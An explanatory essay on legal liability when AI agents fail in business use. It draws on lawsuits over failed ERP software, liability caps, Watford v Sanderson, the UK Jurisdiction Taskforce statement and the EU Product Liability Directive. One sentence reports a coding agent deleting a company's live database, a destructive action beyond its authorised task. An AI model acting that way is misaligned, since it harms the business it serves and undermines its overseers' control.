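# Who pays when an AI agent fails at work: what lawsuits over failed business software show

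## How business software is bought, how it fails, and what AI agents add

Organisations use enterprise software to keep their accounts, pay their staff, track their stock and buy their supplies. The largest packages, called enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems, combine these functions around one shared store of data. SAP and Oracle are among the best-known sellers. Installing an ERP system can cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bloomberg Law's *Common Legal Issues and Recent Decisions in Software Development and Implementation Disputes*, and some clients give up before the work is finished. For decades the buyers and sellers of failed systems have argued, sometimes in court, about who should bear the loss.

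Companies are now adding AI agents to the same systems. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and carries out actions in other systems, often without anyone approving each step. It may order stock, pay an invoice or answer a customer. When it does this badly, somebody loses money, and the firms that might have to pay are largely the ones that had disputes over the older software. One view is that their contracts should decide who pays. Another is that the agent's makers and sellers should pay, and a third is that the organisation using it should. All three views rely on rules that developed around ordinary software projects, so it helps to know how such a project runs.

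### The parties and the stages

The vendor licenses the software. The integrator, usually a consulting firm, configures it, connects it to the client's other systems and transfers the old records. The client pays for all this and runs its business on the result. Often the client signs separate contracts with the vendor and the integrator, so when something breaks, the vendor can blame the installation and the integrator can blame the product. The law firm Mayer Brown assumes the same split for AI agents in *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026), where the client buys the AI tools directly and the integrator works on them with the client's authority.

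A project usually starts with a tender, in which the client describes what it wants and suppliers bid, and trouble can start at this stage. According to a speaker at a talk reported by SCL, a society for technology lawyers, clients are in a hurry, struggle to define their requirements, and let work begin while the lawyers are still negotiating. *Lessons From ERP Lawsuits* (Fulmer, 2025) describes sales teams who promise ready-made products for the client's industry in video meetings and deliberately put nothing in writing. Fulmer writes rather fiercely from the customer's side, but Mayer Brown, in more measured language, also observes that integrators have a financial reason to understate scope and price to win the deal. It adds that clients likewise have a financial reason to ask for more without paying more.

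The winning bid becomes a statement of work, the contract document listing what the integrator will deliver, when and for how much. The parties sign it well before anyone knows what will drive the cost. If the client pays by the hour, the client carries the risk of overruns. A fixed price moves that risk to the integrator, who charges a premium for it, and the two sides may then spend the project disputing what the price included. Some contracts share savings and overruns against a target budget, but someone still has to define the target. Vague wording can cause problems later. For example, if the statement of work calls for "collaboration" on moving the client's data but names no deliverable, the client has little to enforce when the data arrives in a mess.

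The parties can't foresee everything, so they agree on changes as they go. A change request should record the new work, its price and its effect on the schedule. But in practice, a manager asks for an extra report and a consultant says yes. A year later, the integrator blames the delay on the client's requests, while the client insists the report was part of the original agreement. Fulmer notes that the written change records often become the evidence of who derailed the project.

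Lawyers at Loeb, an American firm that litigates failed implementations, told a group of company lawyers in February 2026 that most failures stem from inadequate testing. They meant that nobody had run a normal working day through the system from end to end, tested it at peak volumes, or run the old and new payrolls side by side. Litigators see the projects that ended in disputes, so their "most" comes from a skewed sample. The claim is still plausible, because testing is the last chance to find earlier mistakes cheaply. Suppliers commonly underestimate the work of cleaning and moving old records, for example, and errors in the data surface only when staff try to use it.

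Acceptance is the client's formal agreement, usually after tests, that what the supplier delivered meets the contract. Go-live is the day the business starts to depend on the new system. Both often trigger payments, so the supplier has an interest in reaching them early. If a client signs despite known defects, the supplier may later treat its problems as support requests rather than failures of the installation. Other clients learn how serious the problems are only after go-live, as the manufacturer Lufkin Industries did before it sued IBM.

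### The legal vocabulary

A client whose project has failed will normally begin by claiming breach of contract, meaning that the supplier did not do what it promised. The standard remedy is enough money to put the client in the position it would have been in if the supplier had kept its promise. Many of the important promises are warranties, which cover the quality or performance of the goods or services. They tend to give the client little protection. According to Fulmer, suppliers draft nearly all ERP contracts and typically limit the client's remedy to having the supplier redo the work.

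The sales team often makes the most attractive promises before the contract is signed, and the contract leaves them out. To sue over these promises, the client must show misrepresentation, a false statement of fact that led it to sign. Courts distinguish specific claims from "puffery", the general boasting that no sensible buyer relies on. A misrepresentation is fraudulent if the speaker knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. Suppliers guard against misrepresentation suits with a non-reliance clause, in which the client states that it did not rely on promises left out of the contract.

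Negligence belongs to the law of tort, which covers wrongs that do not depend on a contract. It makes a person liable for foreseeable harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care, provided that the person owed the victim a duty of care. In software disputes, that duty is the obstacle. Under the economic loss rule, which is mainly American, a party that has suffered purely financial loss from a failed bargain must recover it in contract, not in tort. English law has a similar effect because it seldom recognises a duty to protect others from purely financial harm unless one party has taken on responsibility towards the other. The economic loss rule has exceptions, and Fulmer notes that in California it does not bar a properly pleaded claim that fraud induced the contract.

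If nobody was careless and nobody gave a warranty, English law generally leaves the loss with whoever suffered it. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises the position this way, drawing on a legal statement that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published in July 2026. The Taskforce is an industry-led group that sets out how English law applies to new technology. Its statements do not bind the courts, as Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts* pointed out when discussing the draft.

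Three kinds of clause then change how much a liable party pays. A liability cap limits the damages one party can owe, often to the fees for a given period. An exclusion removes liability for certain kinds of loss, especially consequential loss, which follows indirectly from the breach. The usual example is the profit a shop loses while its tills are down, though courts differ on which losses count as consequential. An indemnity, which works in the client's favour, is a promise to cover another party's loss, usually from claims by outsiders, such as a lawsuit against the client over a patent infringed by the vendor's code.

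Fulmer reports that courts generally enforce liability caps unless the client can show fraud, intentional misconduct or gross negligence, meaning conduct far below the ordinary standard of care. This explains much of how clients plead. A client that has lost $20 million and faces a $2 million cap has a strong reason to allege fraud, even if another description fits the failure better.

### How often projects overrun, and by how much

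Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, examined 1,471 projects and found an average cost overrun of 27%. But one project in six exceeded its budget by 200% on average and its schedule by almost 70%. In a later sample of 1,355 public-sector projects, Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Overspend?*, found that the typical project met its budget but took 24% longer than planned.

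*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account of the pattern. It covers 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014, of which 4,677 had usable figures for estimated and actual cost. The median project cost what was estimated, but the mean cost was 1.8 times the estimate because a small number of projects went far over budget. The worst overrun in relative terms was on a minor workflow project budgeted at $1,500, which cost $425,000, or about 280 times the estimate. In 495 projects, roughly one in nine, the cost was more than double the estimate.

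Above that point the overruns follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme values thin out slowly. On the fitted curve, a project that has already doubled its budget has a (*x*/2)<sup>−1.3</sup> chance of ending above *x* times the budget, which is about 40% for four times the budget and 12% for ten times. Under the bell curve that managers commonly assume, such projects would hardly ever occur. More projects exceeded ten times their budget than even the power law predicts.

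Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that software overruns follow a power law because the parts of a system depend on each other, so trouble in one spreads. They simulated 5,000 projects of 300 components each, let one component overrun at random, passed the same overrun to every component connected to it, and again got a power law. Because they chose the connections and the rule for spreading themselves, the simulation shows only that the explanation could work.

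The sample probably makes the industry look better than it is. It leaves out cancelled projects, and only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached agreed to take part, presumably the better-organised ones. But ERP projects, the subject of many of the lawsuits, did better than the rest, with a mean of 1.3 times the estimate.

*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025) compares IT with 22 other types of project and finds that IT cost overruns have the fattest tail. Percival, who summarised the paper in a newsletter, reports that only about 41% of 5,360 IT projects went over budget, a smaller share than for most project types, but the 18% that overran by more than half did so by 453% on average. The paper puts the tail's exponent at or below 1 (Percival gives 0.92), which means a fatter tail than the comparable 1.3 in the 2022 study. Below 1, the fitted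 curve has no finite average. Any actual set of projects has a finite average, but it will keep jumping as new projects with extreme overruns join the data.

These figures measure the cost of building the systems. They exclude running costs and the orders a client lost because its warehouse stopped working, though lost orders are often the larger part of a lawsuit. The figures suggest why a cap set at the supplier's fees can look reasonable to both sides at signing but absurd to one of them later. Most projects never come near the cap, but the few that do may exceed it many times over.

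### Why the reported cases are a poor sample

Very few disputes over these failures reach the law reports, so the reports are a limited guide to how the losses fall in practice. In the American federal courts, 0.4% of the civil cases that ended in the year to September 2025 reached trial, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Cases Terminated, by Nature of Suit and Action Taken*. Among suits over "other contracts" between citizens of different states, a category that would include many software disputes, 193 of 11,348 reached trial, or 1.7%. Not all the rest settled, since judges dismiss some claims and decide others on written submissions.

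The Law Gazette reports a settlement rate of just over 80% in England's Technology and Construction Court in the year to September 2024, but that court hears far more construction disputes than technology ones. DLA Piper's *Annual Technology And Construction Court Report 2019 Highlights* counted 16 technology cases and 164 construction cases. In Queen Mary University of London's survey *An insight into resolving Technology, Media and Telecoms Disputes* (2016), only 41% of disputes ended in an amicable settlement, and respondents used litigation most even though they preferred arbitration. It seems safe to say that few technology disputes end in a published judgment, but the common claim that nearly all of them settle or go to arbitration is too strong.

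The disputes that reach a public judgment are not a random sample. Linklaters' *A rare judgment on a tech dispute* gives the usual explanation for why judgments are rare, which is that the facts of a failed project are so tangled that both sides prefer to settle. Other disputes go to arbitration, which is generally confidential, and Fulmer believes that vendors like it for that reason. Even large disputes can end without a judgment. IEEE Spectrum's *Lawsuits Show It Takes Two Parties to Spark IT Project Dumpster Fire* describes how the utility National Grid sued its integrator, Wipro, to recover about $140 million in fees after a botched ERP project. Wipro called the allegations baseless and then paid $75 million to settle, so no court ruling explains that figure.

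The cases that reach a decision probably lean towards those in which the client had to show fraud to get past a liability cap, or in which the two sides read a clause in opposite ways and each expected to win. Many American decisions also come at an early stage, when the judge assumes that the client's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim. The cases are therefore good evidence of what the rules are, but weak evidence of how often clients recover money, or how much.

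### The chain behind an AI agent

An AI agent involves more companies than conventional business software. The vendor often licenses the most important component, the AI model, from the company that trained it, known as the model developer. A host, typically a cloud provider, supplies the computers. The integrator and the client have the same roles as before, though AI laws often call the client the deployer. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act distinguishes providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems, and deployers. The Act has no separate category for integrators, which might count as system providers or deployers depending on how much they build.

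*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an agent as a wrapper, a layer of coordinating software around a model that somebody else runs. The wrapper sends the model the request, the desired outcome and a list of available tools. The model returns text and instructions, for instance to order 400 cases from a certain supplier. The wrapper accepts or rejects the instruction, calls the purchasing system, reads the result and repeats the process. One wrong order may have passed through the products of four or five firms.

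No single party sees all of an agent's risks. A user knows best what the agent is for but may not know about weaknesses that the developer found, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026). The developer cannot fully foresee risks that arise only once someone has combined the model with particular tools in a particular business. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses Cobbe and colleagues' term "accountability horizon" to describe how a company can usually see only as far along the chain as the firms it has contracts with. Its contractual rights generally stop there too. A client with no contract with the model developer would have to sue it in tort, and would then face the economic loss rule.

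Longer chains are familiar enough from ordinary software. Three features of agents are less so, although each is partly a matter of degree.

An AI agent acts without a person approving each step. Older purchasing software can also reorder goods by itself when stock falls below a set level, but a person chose that level and another person can look it up. An agent works out its own steps from a general goal and can take many of them before anyone checks. It may also make a mistake that no one thought to forbid, as when a coding agent deleted the live database of the software company PocketOS.

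An agent may also respond to identical requests with different actions, because most language models generate text partly at random. This undermines the traditional acceptance test, in which the parties run a procedure once and record whether it passed. An agent that fails once in a hundred attempts will pass such a test 99 times out of 100. Mayer Brown therefore recommends basing acceptance on statistical performance over an agreed set of trial cases, with agreed thresholds.

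Finally, the model can change after go-live. Vendors update ordinary software too, but they can usually list what they changed. A new model may be better overall but worse at the one task the client cares about, and the vendor may not know. The client will then have signed off tests of a product it no longer has. Mayer Brown says the client and the integrator should normally approve a change of model version together, but this is little help if the vendor or the model developer makes the change on its own. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce has suggested that software updates could support the view that an application's developer owes a duty of care, which A&O Shearman thought some readers would find surprising.

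### A weekend's orders: an invented example

Suppose a distributor pays a vendor $400,000 a year for an AI agent that does its purchasing, and pays an integrator $1.5 million to install it. The agent passes its tests and goes live. Later, over one weekend, it orders $9 million of goods that the distributor does not want. The distributor has to take the goods and resells them for $3 million, losing $6 million.

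On Monday morning, the vendor, the integrator and the distributor all have something to explain. The vendor changed the model the agent runs on. The integrator set no spending limit. The distributor's stock records contained duplicates, and the staff who were supposed to review the agent's orders had stopped doing so. A daily spending limit would have cut the orders short whatever the model did, and so would a buyer who looked at the list on Saturday.

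The vendor's contract caps its liability at twelve months' fees, which is $400,000, and the integrator's contract caps its liability at its fees, which are $1.5 million. Even if the distributor wins every argument about fault, it will bear $4.1 million of the $6 million itself unless it can avoid the caps.

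## The view that the parties' contract should decide who pays

People who hold this view would divide the distributor's $4.1 million loss as the contracts provide. The distributor is a business that knew when it signed that the vendor would owe at most a year's fees. It could have asked for a higher limit, gone to another supplier, bought insurance or given the agent less freedom. A court that moved the loss to the vendor would give the distributor protection it had not paid for. On this view, the same rule applies to a payroll system and an AI agent, because in both cases the firms agreed in advance who would bear the loss.

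### The Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce gave this view some support in its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, published on 7 July 2026. The Taskforce says six barristers drafted the Statement in consultation with eight other experts, and the public could comment on a draft in January and February. The Statement is not binding, but the law firm Mills & Reeve expects it to influence judges, and Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

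The Taskforce also has a reason to find English law adequate. Part of its job is to promote the use of English law for new technology (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). Its chair, the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, acknowledged this aim in a lecture in Sydney, arguing that commercial parties will choose legal systems that make clear who is liable when AI causes harm (*Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, 2026).

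The Taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*, the draft used "autonomous" to mean able to produce outputs that nobody had determined or programmed in advance. Such a technology's outputs don't follow predictably from its inputs, its reasoning is opaque, and its user has limited control over what it produces. Under this definition, the distributor's agent is AI, but a program that reorders goods when stock falls to a fixed level is not.

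Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the Taskforce as saying that contract "will generally be the primary basis" for dividing liability among the firms in an AI supply chain, and that the fact that a contract concerns AI "poses no special difficulty". A court would read the warranties, indemnities, caps and exclusions as it would for any other product, subject to the usual legal limits on what parties can agree. For example, if a developer warrants that its system will reach a stated accuracy and it falls short, the developer has broken the contract however careful it was. Negligence matters mainly where no contract covers the loss, and the Taskforce suggested in its draft that such cases may be rare in practice.

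All of this describes what the law is, and the Taskforce does not propose reforms. It also left out some questions, including how AI systems form contracts, so the Statement does not help the distributor work out whether it had to accept the goods its agent ordered. A lawyer could agree that contract law applies readily to agents and still think the contracts themselves are bad. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Whittaker, who sat on the expert group, writes in passing that the parties are free to allocate risk, but that how negotiations work in practice is a different issue. An argument that contracts *should* decide needs a reason to trust the bargains that businesses make.

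### Watford v Sanderson

The English Court of Appeal gave such a reason in the leading software case, *Watford Electronics Ltd v Sanderson CFL Ltd* (2001). Watford was a family-owned company that sold computer products, mainly by mail order, and took in about £1.5 million a month. In 1992 it bought a package called Mailbrain and accounting software from Sanderson to control its orders, stock and accounts. The contract was three single sheets with Sanderson's standard terms on the back.

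The system went into use in early 1993 and did not perform satisfactorily. Watford had paid Sanderson £104,596 by the time it replaced the system in 1996. It then claimed a little over £5.5 million, about 53 times what it had paid. About £4.4 million of the claim was for lost profit, and nearly £1 million was for the extra cost of running the business on a defective system.

Sanderson relied on a clause with two sentences. The first barred either side from claiming indirect or consequential losses. The second limited Sanderson's liability to the price of the equipment or software in question. Watford's negotiator had tried to change the clause but won only an addendum, in which Sanderson promised to use its best endeavours to put enough resources into the project to minimise any losses.

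Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a firm that deals on its own written standard terms can rely on a clause like this only if it shows that the clause was fair and reasonable when the parties signed. The trial judge decided that Sanderson's clause was not, because its terms were "inflexible and non-negotiable", Watford could not have expected better ones elsewhere, and Sanderson could have bought insurance but chose not to.

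The three appeal judges disagreed and upheld both sentences. Lord Justice Chadwick, who gave the main judgment, began by noting that both companies knew software adapted to a complex business may well fail to satisfy the customer, who may then lose profits. Sanderson was better placed to judge how likely a failure was, and Watford how much it would lose. Insurance was probably available, and both sides knew that the price of the software would depend on who carried the risk. When experienced businesspeople of equal bargaining power have agreed who carries the risk, Chadwick wrote, courts should treat them as "the best judge of the commercial fairness" of their agreement. A court should interfere only if one side took unfair advantage of the other, or if the term was so unreasonable that the other side cannot have understood or considered it. Watford's own terms of sale also weakened its case,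 because they excluded the same kinds of loss and told customers that its prices depended on the exclusion.

Sanderson won only in part. The judges were ruling on preliminary issues and assumed that Watford's allegations were true, so Watford had not yet proved a breach. Chadwick read the clause as not applying to claims for misrepresentation. He also held that Sanderson could avoid liability for consequential loss only if it had kept its promise to use its best endeavours.

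The appeal judges' reasoning also has a weak point, because they took the price to reflect the division of risk even though the trial judge had rejected Sanderson's argument that it lowered its price in return for the clause. They may have been right about how suppliers generally set prices, but this was an assumption, and they had no finding that Watford paid less because of the clause.

### The economic argument

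The same assumption supports the economic case for enforcing contracts. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the distributor's agent will repeat its bad weekend and lose $6 million, which is an average loss of $60,000 a year. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the vendor would be legally responsible every time. The vendor can then expect to pay an average of $4,000 a year if its liability is capped at $400,000, and $60,000 if it isn't. It will therefore want at least $56,000 a year more for an uncapped contract, which adds 14% to its fee, and probably something extra in case its estimate is wrong.

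The distributor could instead limit the agent to $300,000 of orders a day, so the worst weekend would bring in $600,000 of unwanted goods. At the same resale prices, the distributor would lose $400,000, all of it within the vendor's cap. Somebody would have to approve genuine orders above the limit, and some of those would arrive late. If that costs less than $56,000 a year, the distributor does better with a low cap and a spending limit than with an uncapped contract and no limit.

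The vendor is badly placed to make this choice because it does not know what the distributor normally buys on a Saturday. If the vendor had to cover the whole loss, the distributor would also have less reason to set a limit.

The vendor may also sell its agent to a firm that uses it only to buy stationery. If vendors had to pay for every loss, that firm would help pay for the distributor's losses, unless the vendor could tell risky clients from safe ones and charge them differently. Caps let each client decide how much protection to buy. Watford's own terms let customers ask for a higher limit if insurance was available. The National Law Review recommends something similar for AI contracts, with caps set at a multiple of the fees. It adds that a vendor who refuses to indemnify the client for inaccurate outputs may be willing to discuss having a person check them.

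### Contracts that nobody negotiated

The argument is much weaker if the client had no real choice. According to the trade publication Reworked, every major provider of AI to large organisations disclaims any warranty that outputs are accurate, excludes consequential loss, and usually caps its liability at the previous twelve months' fees. A client that dislikes these terms will find much the same ones elsewhere. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins notes that smaller firms may also lack the bargaining power to negotiate their own terms.

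Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, citing data from the contract-data company TermScout, reports that 88% of AI vendors cap their own liability, compared with 81% of sellers of online software generally. Only 38% of AI vendors cap the customer's liability, compared with 44% of online software sellers. Both differences are small next to the gap between how often AI vendors cap their own liability and how often they cap the customer's. These percentages do not show how many customers tried to negotiate, or what they got if they did.

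Reworked adds that the standard disclaimers made commercial sense when a person reviewed every output before acting on it. This seems to me the best part of the objection. A client that reads a draft email before sending it has a chance to catch a mistake. If an agent places orders all weekend, nobody has that chance, yet the client may have signed the same disclaimer.

Defenders of the contract view can fairly answer some of this by arguing that a court can refuse to enforce an unreasonable standard clause without giving up the principle that contracts decide who pays. The 1977 Act exists largely because of standard forms. The Law Commissions, whose report led to the Act, thought injustice unlikely where businesses could negotiate on equal terms, but wanted courts to have control where one side had to take the other's terms or go without.

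Standard terms are also more negotiable than they appear. Sanderson's managing director testified that the company would change its exclusion clause if the sale depended on it, and that it had agreed a higher limit in two contracts and bought insurance for them. In financial services, customers and suppliers have long fought over liability terms. Pinsent Masons' *Supplier AI use ‘requires new approaches to liability and risk allocation’* suggests that banks and insurers should now consider asking for "enhanced" protection where their suppliers use AI.

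I find this convincing for a bank but much less so for a company with twenty employees. The 1977 Act may help the small company less than it hopes. Watford tried to change the clause and got only an addendum that the trial judge called "virtually meaningless", but the Court of Appeal still treated the contract as a bargain between equals.

MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found "no meaningful protection" in the law of England and Wales for businesses and individuals harmed by AI assistants. The Taskforce found the same law adequate. Both could be right, because courts may easily enforce a contract that leaves the client with almost nothing.

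### Risks that nobody can estimate

I made up the 1% in the example above. A real vendor might also have to guess, because it has little experience of how its agent behaves in other people's businesses, and the underlying model may change. The distributor knows even less about the chance of failure. Chadwick's reasoning relied on each side knowing part of what was needed to assess the risk, but the supplier of a new agent may not know its part, the chance of failure.

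A comment published by the law firm Pinsent Masons warns that the courts' deference to contracts "may be difficult to reconcile with the realities of AI", because businesses find it hard to understand and divide the risk. A workshop report carried by Wired-Gov says organisations are using contract and tort law to manage risks that neither was designed for.

The first reply is that uncertainty is a reason to have caps. Chadwick accepted that a supplier sets its price partly by its exposure to "unquantifiable claims" for consequential loss. A vendor that can't estimate or limit its losses will charge a great deal or refuse to sell. A cap gives the vendor a known maximum loss, even if no one can estimate the chance of reaching it.

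The client can do something similar for itself. A daily spending limit of $300,000 works just as well if the chance of a bad weekend turns out to be 10% instead of 1%. This reply is strong for agents that spend money but weaker for agents that answer customers or edit records, because the client can't easily estimate how much the worst thing they might write would cost. Permissions and human checks still help, but the size of the possible loss remains unknown.

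Uncertainty also causes trouble when one side knows more than the other. Suppose the vendor's own tests show that the agent sometimes places the same order repeatedly, and the distributor has never seen the tests. The distributor will then accept a low cap for too little in return, and may not bother with a spending limit. Even experienced negotiators can make this mistake. The contract view works best when the vendor has to disclose what it knows, or when the client can insist on a warranty that makes the vendor pay if the agent performs worse than promised. Short contracts also help, because the parties can change the price and the cap once they have seen the agent at work.

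### What this means for the distributor

To recover anything, the distributor must show that the vendor or the integrator broke a promise or was otherwise legally at fault. The agent's purchase of the wrong goods is not enough on its own. Even if the distributor proves its case against both companies, their liability caps leave $4.1 million of its loss uncovered.

In England the distributor could argue that the vendor's cap was an unreasonable standard term. The court would ask whether the distributor knew about the cap, whether it could have bought a similar agent on better terms, and whether the vendor could have insured. A client paying $400,000 a year probably had some bargaining power, and if it never asked for a higher cap, it will struggle to show that the vendor would have refused. The vendor's lawyers will also want to see the distributor's terms for its own customers.

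If the vendor had agreed to a liability cap of three times its annual fees, the distributor could have recovered $2.7 million but would still have lost $3.3 million. The $300,000 daily limit would have kept the total loss to $400,000. If the statement of work required the integrator to set that limit, the integrator broke its contract and owes up to $1.5 million. If nobody wrote the limit into the contract, supporters of this view will say that the distributor chose to go without it.

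## The view that those who make and sell the agent should pay

Supporters of this view argue that the vendor, and perhaps the model developer behind it, should bear most of the $6 million loss, whatever cap the contract sets. The vendor sold software that could spend $9 million in a weekend with nobody watching, and later changed the model it ran on. The distributor could not inspect the new model and had no good way to tell whether it was worse at buying stock.

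### What the vendor knows and can change

The Future of Life Institute (2023), an advocacy group, argues that the providers of AI systems should bear more liability than the operators when the providers know more about a system, such as how they tested it or what data they trained it on. Even if a vendor shares its test results, a wholesaler may not be able to tell from them what the agent will do in its own warehouse.

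The vendor also learns faster. Suppose it has 500 clients like the distributor, each with a 1% chance a year of the same bad weekend. A single client would see it once a century on average, but the vendor would see it about five times a year and would soon have enough cases to look for a common cause and fix it for everyone. The vendor could spread the cost too. Five losses of $6 million come to $30 million a year, or $60,000 per client, and many businesses would rather pay $60,000 every year than $6 million without warning.

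Spreading the cost works only if the agents don't all fail at once. If a faulty model update caused all 500 agents to fail on the same weekend, the clients would lose $3 billion between them. According to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026), insurers face the same danger because one defect in a widely used model could affect thousands of users at once.

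A better argument is that a vendor that had to pay for the whole loss would have good reason to build a daily spending limit into the agent, and to leave it on unless the client deliberately raised it. Supporters of the contract view want the distributor to set the limit, because the vendor doesn't know what the distributor buys on a Saturday, but the agent can work out a limit from the distributor's past orders. The vendor would have to think of setting a limit only once, instead of leaving each of 500 clients to think of it.

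Negligence law gives vendors only part of this incentive. An essay in Noema explains that American AI developers are generally liable only if they failed to take well-established precautions that would have prevented the injury, and few such precautions exist for a new technology. The law professor Tschider argues that weaknesses in negligence and product liability law, and limits in contracts, help shield the makers of AI products from liability for the harm they cause. Supporters have therefore looked for a rule that does not require proof of carelessness, or a higher standard of care. Lawyers tried both against the sellers of ordinary software, with little success.

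### Goods, products and services

Under American sales law, a merchant who sells goods normally makes an implicit promise that they are fit for their ordinary purpose. A firm that supplies a service usually promises only to take reasonable care. A client whose software fails would therefore prefer that the software count as goods, because the client would not have to show that anyone was careless.

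The best-known American decision on the point is *Advent Systems v. Unisys*, from the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit in 1991. Advent, a British company, made a system of hardware and software for storing engineering drawings, and Unisys agreed to sell it in the United States. When Unisys pulled out, Advent sued, and a jury awarded it about $4.5 million. Unisys argued that the contract was for goods and was unenforceable because it did not state a quantity in writing, as sales law required.

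The judges accepted that software could be goods. They reasoned that a compact disc of a musical performance is goods, although the performance itself is not, and that a program on a disk is also something people can move and sell. They also saw practical advantages in applying one familiar set of rules to software warranties, disclaimers and time limits.

The *Advent* ruling helps a client with a defective program less than it might seem. Nobody in that case was complaining about a defective program, and the law that creates the implied promises also lets the seller disclaim them, which software vendors routinely do. The compact disc comparison also fits an AI agent poorly. The client usually gets access to a program running on another company's computers, rather than a disk or a copy, and that looks more like a service.

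In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), an English judge said in passing that a disk carrying a program is goods but the program alone is not. The European Court of Justice took a broader view in 2021, when it treated a permanent licence for downloaded software as a sale of goods. But it was interpreting rules that protect sales agents, and most AI agents are sold by subscription rather than permanent licence. According to Whittaker's summary, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks an AI system consisting purely of software is unlikely to count as goods.

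Whether software is a "product" is a separate question that matters in tort. Strict product liability makes commercial sellers pay for injuries from foreseeable uses of defective products, even if the sellers were careful. Under the definition in *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), the defect may be in the design, the manufacturing or the accompanying information. England's version is the Consumer Protection Act 1987. According to Clyde & Co, the Act may cover a smart fridge but probably not a standalone AI system. In July 2025 the Law Commission, which advises on reforming English law, announced that it would review how product liability law treats pure software.

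Even if the law changed to treat all software as a product, the distributor would gain little, because strict liability mainly covers injuries to people and damage to their property. The 1987 Act, for example, applies to death, personal injury and damage to private property, as A&O Shearman's *AI liability* notes. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a case about defective ship turbines, the US Supreme Court held that a commercial buyer whose product damages only itself must rely on the warranty. The distributor lost money because its agent bought good stock that nobody wanted, not because the agent damaged anything.

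### Why courts rejected computer malpractice

Malpractice is a professional's failure to meet the standards of the profession. Suing software suppliers for it was attractive because some American states let clients sue professionals in tort for purely financial loss, even when they have a contract with them. "Computer malpractice" could therefore have been a way around the economic loss rule.

In *Chatlos v. NCR* (1979), a federal judge declined to recognise a claim for computer malpractice, reasoning that work does not attract extra liability just because it is complicated and important to business. Most American courts since have agreed. States license doctors and lawyers, require them to train and can stop them from practising, whereas anyone can write and sell software. Programmers also disagree about how to do it well, so a court has no settled standard to apply. Most of the clients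 were businesses that already had rights under their contracts, and judges saw little reason to give them more.

There have been exceptions. In *Diversified Graphics v. Groves* (1989), another federal appeals court upheld a verdict against the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, which had helped a client choose a computer system. The court ruled that the jury could hold the firm to a professional standard, partly because the firm's own guidelines set one. This argument may work better against integrators than vendors, because many integrators are consulting firms that sell their expertise and publish their methods.

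In *Software as a Profession* (2020), the legal scholar Bryan Choi argues that courts have been wrong to focus on licences and exams when deciding whether malpractice law should apply to software developers. Choi thinks malpractice law is useful when skilled work often goes wrong despite proper care and experts disagree about the right method, because a jury then cannot easily say what a reasonable person would have done. Complex software fits this description, since nobody can test every path through it. Choi would therefore have courts ask whether the developer followed a practice that competent people in the field accept.

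This would give clients a claim that courts now refuse, but a developer who used an accepted method would win even if the software failed badly. In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Choi argues against treating the people who build AI models the same way, at least for now, partly because AI services have not become as essential as ordinary software. Choi thinks strict liability suits their work best for the immediate future. The ordinary standard of reasonable care could replace it later if experts come to agree on baseline standards.

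### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, removes much of the argument about classification by making software a product, whether it runs on the buyer's own device or in the cloud. It replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market or first come into use after 8 December 2026. A correction changed the date from 9 December, as Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but an update that substantially modifies an older agent may bring it under the new ones, because the EU treats the result as a new product.

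The vendor counts as the agent's manufacturer. So does a company that sells somebody else's agent under its own brand, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out. A model developer can be liable as the maker of a defective component if its model makes the agent defective. An integrator can become a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the agent outside the vendor's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. The injured person can claim the full amount from any liable company, and no contract can limit that claim.

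The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. But the Directive makes each step easier:

- Once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
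- If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that such defects typically cause, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- If proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure, for instance because the technology is complex, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. Under the Directive's preamble, someone bringing a claim over an AI system does not have to explain how the system works to show that proof is excessively difficult. A manufacturer that controls a later software update also can't escape liability by arguing that the defect first appeared in that update. This may be the most useful rule when an agent's vendor keeps changing the model.

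The distributor can use none of this, because only natural persons can claim and it is a company. The Directive also excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data with any professional use. Purely financial loss does not count on its own. A defect means a lack of the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the preamble expressly separates safety from fitness for use. An agent that orders too much stock is unfit for its job, but it isn't unsafe in the ordinary sense.

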